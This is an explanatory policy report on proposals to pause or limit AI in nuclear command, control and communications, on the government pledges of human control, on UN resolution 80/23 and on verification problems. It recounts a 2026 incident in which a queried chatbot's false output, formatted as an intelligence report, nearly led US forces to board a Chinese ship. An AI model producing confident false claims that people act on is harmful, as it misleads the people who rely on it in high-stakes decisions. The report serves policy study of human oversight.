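# Proposals to Pause AI in Strategic Weapons and to Verify Compliance

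## Strategic weapons and where AI enters them

Strategic weapons are long-range nuclear weapons and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, together with the warning and command systems a state needs to use them. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Some researchers, institutes and campaigners want a voluntary or agreed pause on artificial intelligence (AI) in strategic weapons until international rules exist. Each state would then want to know whether its rivals were keeping to the pause. Arms inspectors have counted missiles and warheads for decades, but no treaty has yet had them check for neural networks.

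The Pentagon defines a strategic attack as any nuclear attack or a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on US Strategic Command. The proposals for a pause concern the nuclear side, above all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces.

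*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never work without that order. The network is also very large. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) puts the number of separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone at more than 100, not counting the ordinary radars, satellites and intelligence networks that feed information into them. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

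### Automation and AI

Computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the US air defence network SAGE began to process radar data by machine. Hays describes the development from SAGE to early-warning radars that filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and to satellites that by the 1970s could detect the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust. Engineers wrote the rules for these programs by hand, such as a rule to raise an alert if an object has a certain speed and path. Hand-written rules are automation. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the code to find out why.

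An AI component gets its behaviour from data, as a neural network does, and the term also covers the hardware that runs it. Narrow machine learning does one job, such as sorting missile tracks from other objects, after training on many examples. Nobody writes the rule it applies, and people usually can't work out that rule by inspecting the finished network. Large language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can summarise, translate or answer questions on almost any subject, so their possible uses inside a headquarters are hard to list in advance. Agents are programs, now usually built around a language model, that carry out a series of steps towards a goal (searching databases, running code, sending messages) without a person approving each one.

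People draw the line between automation and AI in different places. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describe today's missile early warning as "rule-based AI". By that definition, AI has been in NC3 for decades. If AI means only software that learns from data, NC3 may contain rather little of it. Two experts who seem to disagree about how much AI is in NC3 may therefore just be using the word differently. The terms of a pause would first have to define AI.

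### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

The American system is the best documented. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. Force management and planning go on every day, even when there is no alarm.

Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces. Machine learning can predict which part of a missile or radar will fail next, so technicians can replace it early. Mishra and Reiner include predictive maintenance among the supporting jobs that narrow AI already does in NC3, though they do not name a nuclear unit that relies on it. An error here would normally waste money or reduce readiness rather than start a war.

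Planning produces the options a president would choose from. Strategic Command keeps a library of prepared strike plans and can adapt them as a crisis unfolds. Software could simulate how an adversary might respond to each option. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* describes wargaming and decision-support tools as things AI can provide at the strategic level, not as fielded nuclear planning systems. It is not publicly known whether any state uses AI to select nuclear targets. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, says only that states "possibly" do. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours limits on such uses.

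Situation monitoring is the function where AI has advanced furthest. In the full doctrine, it covers missile warning as well as intelligence on possible targets and on events around the world. If a missile were launched from a silo on the other side of the Arctic, an American satellite would detect the heat of its exhaust, and some minutes later radars in Alaska, Greenland or Britain might detect the object itself. US operators do not place much confidence in a warning until independent kinds of sensor, infrared and radar, agree.

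Missile warning systems still have older technology at their core. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls them semi-automated. They detect and track a possible launch, and human operators interpret the results. Some newer software has been added around that core. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, according to Mishra and Reiner. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. Agahi, who reports the project, treats its success as unproven.

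A more ambitious project is still only planned. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited bids for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice asks for results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The output would go to people and directly to other machines, "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the project to the strain on missile-defence crews, who have few interceptors and little time to decide where to send them. The notice does not mention nuclear launch, but a threat picture good enough for those crews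 would also interest the people who warn the president, and it could reach them without any formal decision to put AI into NC3.

The next stage is decision-making, for which Hays gives a warning time of 15 to 30 minutes in an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles fired from submarines. In that time, officials hold a series of scripted conference calls, starting with calls to assess the sensor data. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command join a missile attack conference to discuss possible responses. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and would confirm their identity with codes on a card they carry.

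AI could summarise incoming reports for those on the call, or lay out an adversary's likely reactions. Hays also suggests that clearer warning data might let more people confer for longer. There is no public evidence that AI is used in these conferences today. Strategic Command's stated policy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it. The Defense Innovation Unit's notice allows for other arrangements in its own field, including "human-on-the-loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

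Force direction puts a decision into action, whether the order is to launch or to stop. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, would send short encrypted orders by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check each order against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and on most US weapons an electronic lock prevents arming without the right code. Bombers can turn back, but a land-based missile cannot be disabled after launch.

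AI might help here by routing messages around jamming or detecting problems with authentication. The next generation of protected communications satellites, due to replace the current ones by the 2030s, is designed with room for machine learning. Hays is wary of putting AI near the locks, because their designers meant them to slow things down and AI would add speed. Many who accept AI in the warning system want a firebreak between the warning and launch systems, a deliberate separation so that an AI component's output cannot lead to nuclear use without human action. Kimball would make the separation physical.

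### How much is in use

US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM) has become more open about AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, told the Senate that there were opportunities to bring AI and machine learning (ML) "into the nuclear systems architecture". A year later the present commander, Richard Correll, went further, saying in a statement to a House subcommittee that "AI and ML are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball). He tied this to analyzing and interpreting large streams of data.

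Correll's testimony is the strongest official statement so far, but it is easy to read too much into it. The command's mission includes a lot of ordinary staff work and intelligence analysis, and the passage does not identify a system or mention launch. A commander's annual statement to Congress is also partly a request for money. Still, the testimony makes it harder to sustain Shanahan's judgment of September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into NC3, unless "directly" is read narrowly. Cotton's testimony had already pointed the other way when Shanahan wrote. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) give a more modest assessment than Correll's testimony might suggest. They think nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to conventional planning, intelligence and office work, with some progress continuing,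 for example in the cybersecurity of NC3. Most likely, at the end of 2026, AI is being used around American nuclear command for analysis, data fusion and network defence, and no one outside can say exactly how close it comes to the core command functions.

The public knows much less about the other eight nuclear-armed states. Russia told a treaty conference in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but the passage Kimball quotes does not describe the software those humans use. China has joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this pledge does not describe China's systems either. Shanahan adds that the line between nuclear and conventional networks is even more blurred in some of these states than in the American system. None of this shows whether these states have more or less AI in their nuclear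 forces than the United States.

### Perimeter

Automation can be dangerous without AI. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, to ensure it could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman describes the system in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis the high command would switch it on. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to any surviving missiles.

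Perimeter's logic was a handful of conditions that an engineer could write on one sheet of paper, with nothing learned from data. According to Hoffman, the Soviet leadership considered and rejected a fully automatic version, so the last check on a launch was the judgment of some junior officers, isolated underground, who would have had every reason to believe that their country had been destroyed. A moratorium on AI components would not cover a system like this. A moratorium on all automation near the launch decision would, but it would also cover much old, well-understood software that no nuclear state is likely to give up.

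### What makes an AI component uncontrolled

The worry about AI in strategic weapons is about components outside agreed control. Few people object to a program that predicts when a radar's cooling pump will fail. No treaty defines an uncontrolled AI component, but a working definition is that a component able to affect warning, planning or launch is uncontrolled if it is undeclared, has been altered since its approval, or is not subject to an effective human check.

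An incident in spring 2026 shows how an undeclared model can influence military decisions, although it involved conventional intelligence rather than NC3. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing CNN's four anonymous sources, reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on board. The false conclusion came from a chatbot that an analyst had queried. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered its origin, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that even afterwards it was unclear whether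 the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The same article describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that aims to give three million staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. With access that wide, a model can influence a warning even if no one has installed it in a warning system.

A routine update can change a model after it has been approved. In a hypothetical case, a review board approves a program that classifies missile tracks. Six months later the contractor, for good reasons, retrains it on new launches and sends out the update. The program's name and screens stay the same, but its network has changed, and the board's tests no longer cover the version operators are using. Modern procurement encourages this sort of change. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, wants software whose parts contractors can upgrade independently.

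Even a declared and unaltered AI model can produce warnings that no one has time to check. Such a model might fuse hundreds of sensor feeds and report, within two seconds, a 97 per cent likelihood of attack. An officer would have to approve the report before it went further, but checking the figure against the raw data might take an hour, and the missiles would land in twenty minutes. Requiring the officer's approval would keep a human in the loop but would not provide an effective check.

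### Monitoring, verification and the end of New START

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing, for example by photographing missile silos from a satellite. Verification is judging from that and other evidence whether the party is complying. Governments can disagree about compliance even when monitoring is excellent.

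Some further terms come from the same practice. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a specified version of a system meets stated requirements. The United States already certifies the satellites in its nuclear warning network, but under classified rules and for its own purposes, not to reassure rivals. Managed access is inspection under negotiated limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. An information barrier is equipment or a procedure that lets an inspector see a yes-or-no result but not the secret data behind it. Breakout is a rapid return to a forbidden capability after a period of compliance. It is a natural concern with software because a state can keep a copy of a model it has promised to remove.

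The United States and Russia signed New START, the most recent working example of nuclear verification, in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers, and backed the limits with data exchanges and on-site inspections. It expired in February 2026, and no treaty now caps the two largest arsenals. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their launchers at present numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China if empty silos count, and about 96 for France and Britain together. States could verify much of that freeze with their own satellites, because silos and submarines are large and stay in view for years. They could not use satellites to verify a moratorium on AI components, and they can no longer build on New START's inspections to do so.

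## Government pledges and the proposed moratorium

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of their nuclear forces, but none has promised to keep AI out of them. The existing pledges still allow extensive use of AI. Campaigners for a pause want governments to go further, and how much further depends on exactly what those governments have already pledged.

### What governments have promised

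The United States, Britain and France made the broadest pledge in 2022, in a joint paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. They promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This covers much more than the launch order. Early-warning data inform a president's decision, so on a natural reading people must have some part in producing those data. The three governments did not say how large a part, so even an officer who cannot check a machine's output might count as involved.

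Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement in November 2024. According to both sides' published accounts of their meeting, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and to develop military AI prudently. The pledge on human control covers only the decision itself, so both governments could keep it while using neural networks to detect an attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, as long as a person chose among them.

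The United States and Russia each stated a position in writing for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States said it would keep a human in the loop, in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is as broad as the 2022 wording and also covers the order to stop. Russia's report gives human judgment a decisive role, along with strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders, and calls the approach "an immutable constant". It describes Russian practice as Russia sees it and does not specify any step that machines are barred from taking.

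In 2024, Congress also passed a law making it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions. Kimball, who collected all these texts for a speech in July 2026, considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them. A statute is harder to undo, but it does not give Russia or China the right to verify US compliance.

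In 2023 the State Department drafted a Political Declaration on the military use of AI, a set of voluntary guidelines. The draft included the 2022 pledge almost word for word, but the published version omits it. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 60 countries, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed human control where AI is used in nuclear command, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). By 2026 Kimball found American, Russian and Chinese support for the summit series lacking.

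He also points out that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each puts a human in the loop in practice. One government may mean an officer who compares raw infrared and radar data, while another may mean one who presses a key to confirm.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the question to the United Nations in 2025, which led the General Assembly to adopt resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December. The resolution has four operative paragraphs.

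In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" extends the demand beyond AI, so an unsupervised launch system that ran on hand-written rules would also breach it. In paragraph 2 the Assembly urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily, as far as national security allows, on how they carry this out. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in paragraph 3, and puts the subject on the agenda of the next annual session in paragraph 4.

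These paragraphs would not stop a state from installing a neural network in its warning system. Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not legally binding, despite the verb "demands". When Mexico presented the draft, its delegate stressed how little it was asking. The text would set up no new process or mechanism and would have no budgetary cost, the delegate said, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a transcript of the disarmament committee's debate.

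The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, records that China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although most of them say they already meet its central demand.

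Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by a disarmament campaign group, lists separate votes on two passages that some members opposed. A preamble paragraph on technical failings, including "hallucinations" (confident outputs with no basis in fact), passed by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The decision to return to the subject in 2026 passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

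After the committee vote, France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) says the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the same statement, the three states repeated their 2022 pledge of human control, although they could not support a resolution demanding it. Their complaint about balance has some basis, because the preamble mentions benefits mainly for disarmament and its verification and does not consider whether AI might make a false alarm less likely. But Australia made much the same complaint and still supported the text, so lack of balance alone can hardly explain the three votes against.

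The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), although it had voted for a similar text in 2024. It warned that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. France and Britain were not among the five states that opposed the companion resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear one.

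Russia gave the fullest reasons. Its delegate told the committee that separating AI in nuclear forces from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main parties to any such discussion. The delegate also called the draft premature because governments share no definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

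Russia's point about definitions is fair. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that many of the 2025 talks on AI and security were still about terminology and identifying concerns. Governments had by then discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, but they still disagreed on whether a weapon has to identify targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. But paragraph 3 of Mexico's text asks states to develop common understandings, which is the groundwork Russia found missing. Russia's real preference seems to be for talks among fewer states.

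Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on the resolution, but China, India and Pakistan are. None of those three publicly disputes the principle. China had affirmed it with Biden, and India and Pakistan both spoke in favor of human control at the following session. China's remarks on a different resolution at the same committee meeting may help explain its abstention. Its delegate objected to uniform standards for nuclear transparency and insisted that each state apply such measures voluntarily and according to its own conditions. China would presumably also resist a request to publish doctrine on AI in nuclear command.

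### The debate in 2026

Under paragraph 4, the subject was due to return to the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026. The Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told the committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan warned that armies already use AI to identify targets, and that AI without human control could make existing problems worse. The United States held that the UN was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain, as PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports. These accounts describe a debate but do not mention a vote on a successor to resolution 80/23.

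Russia won a committee vote for an AI resolution of its own, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. The resolution covers access to the technology and the danger of monopoly, and explicitly excludes military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The same article describes a Security Council meeting in September at which the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's representative called for restrictions and close cooperation.

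The two governments had planned AI talks of their own for that month, around an expected meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Washington on 24 September. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times just before the meeting, describes how China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. The experts' proposals for the occasion still built on the sentence that Biden and Xi had agreed on nearly two years earlier.

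The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026 from the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright and entered into force in January 2021. They warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference. Although the treaty's parties are the governments most opposed to nuclear weapons, their reported demand was for human control rather than a pause.

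### What a pause would stop

While a promise of human control governs what people do alongside a machine, a moratorium would bar the machine itself, and it could take effect at any of several stages: research, testing, integration or use. For a neural network that sorts missile tracks, research means training it on recorded launches. In testing, engineers might run it on live sensor data, disconnected from the crew's screens, and compare its answers with the crew's. Integration means connecting its output to the warning system, and use begins when crews act on that output.

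Alice Saltini, a researcher at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank in London, proposed a pause on integrating neural networks into NC3 in an article written for a 2023 meeting of NPT members. Existing rule-based software could stay, since Saltini thinks the hazards lie in systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would join, with the five NPT nuclear powers opening the discussion.

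The article is less consistent about when the pause should end. Near the beginning, Saltini wants it to last until the technology is "fully explainable" and its limitations are solved. In the last paragraph, the pause would end once states have robust criteria for deployment, or once the models are substantially easier to interpret and more reliable. Nobody can yet fully explain a large neural network, so the first condition might make the pause permanent. What counts as "substantially" is a matter of opinion, so a government that wanted to resume could announce that its own models had improved enough.

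Saltini's longer report for ELN, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), came from a project supported by the US State Department's arms control bureau. It narrows the earlier proposal. According to ELN's summary, the five NPT powers should "swiftly" suspend the integration only of high-risk AI models, until they have agreed a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. For other models, Saltini recommends official bilateral talks on keeping humans in control and unofficial expert meetings on technical issues.

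Limiting the pause to high-risk models makes it easier for states to accept, but also harder to apply. The report provides the basis of a method for sorting models by risk, which states could use to set the threshold. But they would have to agree on a threshold before the pause could begin, and on the full framework before it could end. Any of the five states could delay either agreement. A state that disliked the pause would delay its start, and a state that was behind in AI might prefer to delay its end.

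Among the better-known proposals, only these two are true moratoria. The others set limits that allow AI in nuclear command under certain conditions. These limits have no end date because they are not intended to last only until the technology improves.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wrote its framework with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The framework followed three years of meetings among experts from the five NPT powers, the last in Geneva in December 2024. It would allow AI to support decisions but never to replace human judgment. If a probabilistic model helps detect threats, operators should have another source to compare it with. The launch command should be air-gapped from early warning and decision support, with no network connection between them.

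It also contains some outright bans. The five states would undertake not to develop, deploy or use AI in NC3 to disrupt one another's nuclear systems, and to avoid developing or using AI that might start a pre-emptive strike based on a prediction. To check compliance, the two organisations propose national inspections and audits, and regular technical meetings, but they expect international verification to be particularly difficult because algorithms, unlike missiles, are invisible. For now, they would accept a joint declaration by the five leaders, which the Security Council might endorse.

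In July 2026, a larger and more varied group met near Rome. Its more than 200 participants included laureates, religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), which participants call the Rome Declaration, asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also holds that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch, and that nuclear states should review their own forces for weaknesses AI could exploit.

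The declaration does not define "reckless", and every government believes its own programmes are careful. Nikita Gryazin of ELN, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules. The declaration also calls for a coordinated slowdown, with verification, of frontier AI development (the most capable general models). This demand is separate from the treaty on nuclear command, though it might in time slow the research that armed forces borrow from.

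Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, presented more specific firebreaks to the same assembly. He wants nuclear-armed states to physically separate AI from launch authority and to rule out AI-assisted software both for choosing targets in nuclear war plans and for "adaptive" targeting, in which software would work out new targets after a nuclear war had begun. States would make these commitments in a binding agreement or through coordinated action, and would report regularly on their AI tools to a standing group of governmental experts, which could consider further limits. This reporting duty goes further than the voluntary briefings in resolution 80/23, though states would still be describing their own systems.

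The proposals for the US-China talks of September 2026 address the separate danger of an AI system attacking the other side's nuclear command. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed explicit red lines barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries would not use the same term for different degrees of autonomy.

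Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas when The Straits Times reported them. The hotline has a poor precedent, since Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023.

| Proposal | Parties | What it would stop | Components covered | When it ends | Verification offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltini, 2023: moratorium | All nine nuclear-armed states, starting with the five NPT powers | Integration | Neural networks in NC3 | When states have robust criteria, or models are substantially more interpretable and reliable | None yet; the pause would give time to discuss methods |
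| Saltini, 2024: moratorium | The five NPT powers | Integration | High-risk AI models in NC3 | When the states agree a comprehensive risk framework | None in the recommendation |
| Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, 2025: limits | The five NPT powers, later all nuclear states | Use in place of human judgment; also development and use for attacks on rivals' NC3 or automatic pre-emptive strikes | AI in NC3, including decision support | No end date | National audits and technical meetings |
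| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026: limits | States joining a new treaty | "Reckless" integration; automated final launch decisions | AI in nuclear command, control and launch systems | No end date | None for the treaty; nuclear states review their own forces |
| Kimball, 2026: limits | Nuclear-armed states | Use for choosing nuclear targets; any route from AI to nuclear use without human approval | AI in warning, launch and targeting | No end date | Regular reports to a standing expert group |
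| Sisson and Jiang, 2026, in The Straits Times: limits | United States and China | AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command; AI decisions to use nuclear weapons | AI in cyber operations and nuclear command | No end date | None reported; a hotline for incidents |

None of these proposals would stop all research or testing. The Future of Life Institute and its partner come closest, with their bans on developing AI for a few hostile purposes. It makes sense for Saltini's moratoria to allow research and testing, because the 2023 version ends when neural networks become more reliable, and making them more reliable requires that work. But a state could comply with the pause for years while keeping a finished, tested model in a laboratory.

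### Four systems under the proposals

**Predictive maintenance.** The official pledges do not cover a neural network that warns technicians about a failing radar pump, and the limits would require only some auditing and reporting. Read literally, Saltini's 2023 article would stop its use if the pump belonged to a warning radar, because the article in places covers all neural networks in NC3, though elsewhere it refers to "critical" systems. The 2024 version would very probably allow it as low-risk.

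The drafting matters even for a program that predicts faults in launch equipment, because the program needs readings from that equipment. If a cable carries the readings out of a missile silo and nothing can travel back in, the arrangement arguably respects Kimball's physical separation, but it does not if the program can also send commands, for example to run a diagnostic test.

A moratorium would add most to existing pledges in the case of a missile-warning classifier, which labels radar tracks as missiles or debris. The Biden-Xi sentence does not cover such a classifier, because the classifier decides nothing about using nuclear weapons. The 2022 pledge and the American report of 2026 do cover it, since its output informs the president, but they require only that people be involved. Under Saltini's 2023 proposal, no state could connect the classifier to its warning system until the pause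 ended. The 2024 proposal would have the same effect if the parties rated such models high-risk, and they could hardly do otherwise, because a false alarm is the danger Saltini puts first.

The proposed limits would allow the classifier to be used in warning. The Future of Life Institute would require a second source of information alongside it. The American system already has this in its separate infrared and radar sensors, provided that one model does not process both. Kimball would require a physical break between warning and launch. Under the Rome Declaration, whether a particular installation was allowed would depend on whether it was reckless. Sisson and Jiang's red lines, as reported, do not cover warning.

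Supporters of limits can fairly argue that a good classifier might prevent a false alarm, and that a moratorium would forbid it along with the bad ones. France, Britain and the United States made essentially this objection to resolution 80/23, and it is much stronger against a pause than against a resolution that prohibits nothing. Saltini answers that a warning model has very little real data to learn from, so its makers could not show that it was good. The choice between a pause and a limit depends largely on which side should have to prove its case first.

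A pause on integration would also raise questions about software already in service. NORAD's Pathfinder was combining sensor data before any moratorium existed, and Saltini does not propose removing such tools. Neither version of the proposal specifies whether retraining a fielded model counts as a new integration. If it does not, a contractor could replace most of a network and call it maintenance, but if it does, crews might be left with a model that its makers know is out of date and are not allowed to correct.

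Kimball takes the strictest position on software that proposes which silos or command posts to strike, and would forbid AI assistance in both peacetime planning and wartime retargeting. The Future of Life Institute would accept such software as decision support under human control, as long as no one targeted civilians or non-military infrastructure. Saltini's moratoria would pause it if it was part of NC3 and used a neural network (or, under the later version, a model rated high-risk). The 2022 pledge would require a person to take part in the planning, while the Biden-Xi sentence would require one only to make the eventual decision.

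A permanent ban is easiest to defend for retargeting during a war, when a commander might have only minutes to review a machine's list. The case is weaker for peacetime planning, because staff can spend months checking each target by hand. "AI-assisted" is also hard to define in this field. Planners can automate the matching of weapons to targets with mathematical programs that engineers wrote line by line. A ban that covered these programs would be very broad, but exempting them would work only if inspectors could distinguish them from AI.

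All the moratoria and most of the limits apply only to AI in nuclear command systems. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship was outside those systems. The Future of Life Institute notes that even if every state kept AI out of nuclear command, the officials who brief a leader would use it to gather their material quickly. A pause limited to formal NC3 systems would not affect these officials, so its drafters would have to decide which earlier steps in gathering and passing on information it should cover.

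**Automatic launch.** Nearly all the texts oppose systems that could fire nuclear weapons without human approval. The five NPT powers have each said or implied that they would not have one, the Assembly has demanded the same of all states, and each set of limits rules out at least those that use AI. A moratorium therefore adds little, and may even offer less than the pledges because it is temporary. Nobody proposing one wants automatic launch to become acceptable when the pause expires, so a permanent ban fits this case better.

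The texts differ on whether they cover launch systems that contain no AI. Saltini's moratoria would not apply to a system that ran on hand-written rules, and Jiang's red line covers only AI. The Rome Declaration refers to any "automated system", Kimball's firebreaks would block any nuclear use without human approval, and paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23 covers all nuclear command systems. Perimeter, as the Soviet Union built it, could probably comply with all of them, because duty officers in the bunker had to act before the command rockets flew. The nuclear powers have not begun to negotiate a shared definition of control, which would have to settle whether those officers exercised it in any useful sense.

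## How AI errors could lead to nuclear use

An AI component could help start a nuclear war by giving a false warning or bad advice, if the people around it believed it or had no time to check. The safety case for a pause therefore does not depend on a machine firing missiles by itself. Researchers outside government cannot observe AI in real NC3, so they have to rely on past false alarms, experiments with people doing simpler jobs, and simulated crises.

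### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate sensor would produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm in one quiet period out of 10,000. Over a billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time:

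P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

A second sensor would screen out nearly all the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same accuracy, it would confirm 980 of the real attacks but only 10 of the 100,000 false alarms, so 99 per cent of the alarms given by both sensors would be real. The improvement shrinks quickly if the sensors tend to make the same mistakes.

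| When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second also gives one | Real attacks both detect, per billion periods | False alarms from both, per billion periods | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent) | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 980 | 1,000 | about 50% |
| 1 time in 10 | 980 | 10,000 | about 9% |
| Every time | 980 | 100,000 | about 1% |

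Infrared satellites and radar give American operators independent evidence of an attack because they detect different physical signals, so a cloud that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite will not cause one on a radar. AI could weaken this independence. Two contractors might train an infrared model and a radar model on the same simulated attacks, and any mistake in the simulation would then affect both models. If a single model combined the two feeds, one error in that model could look like a detection confirmed by both sensors.

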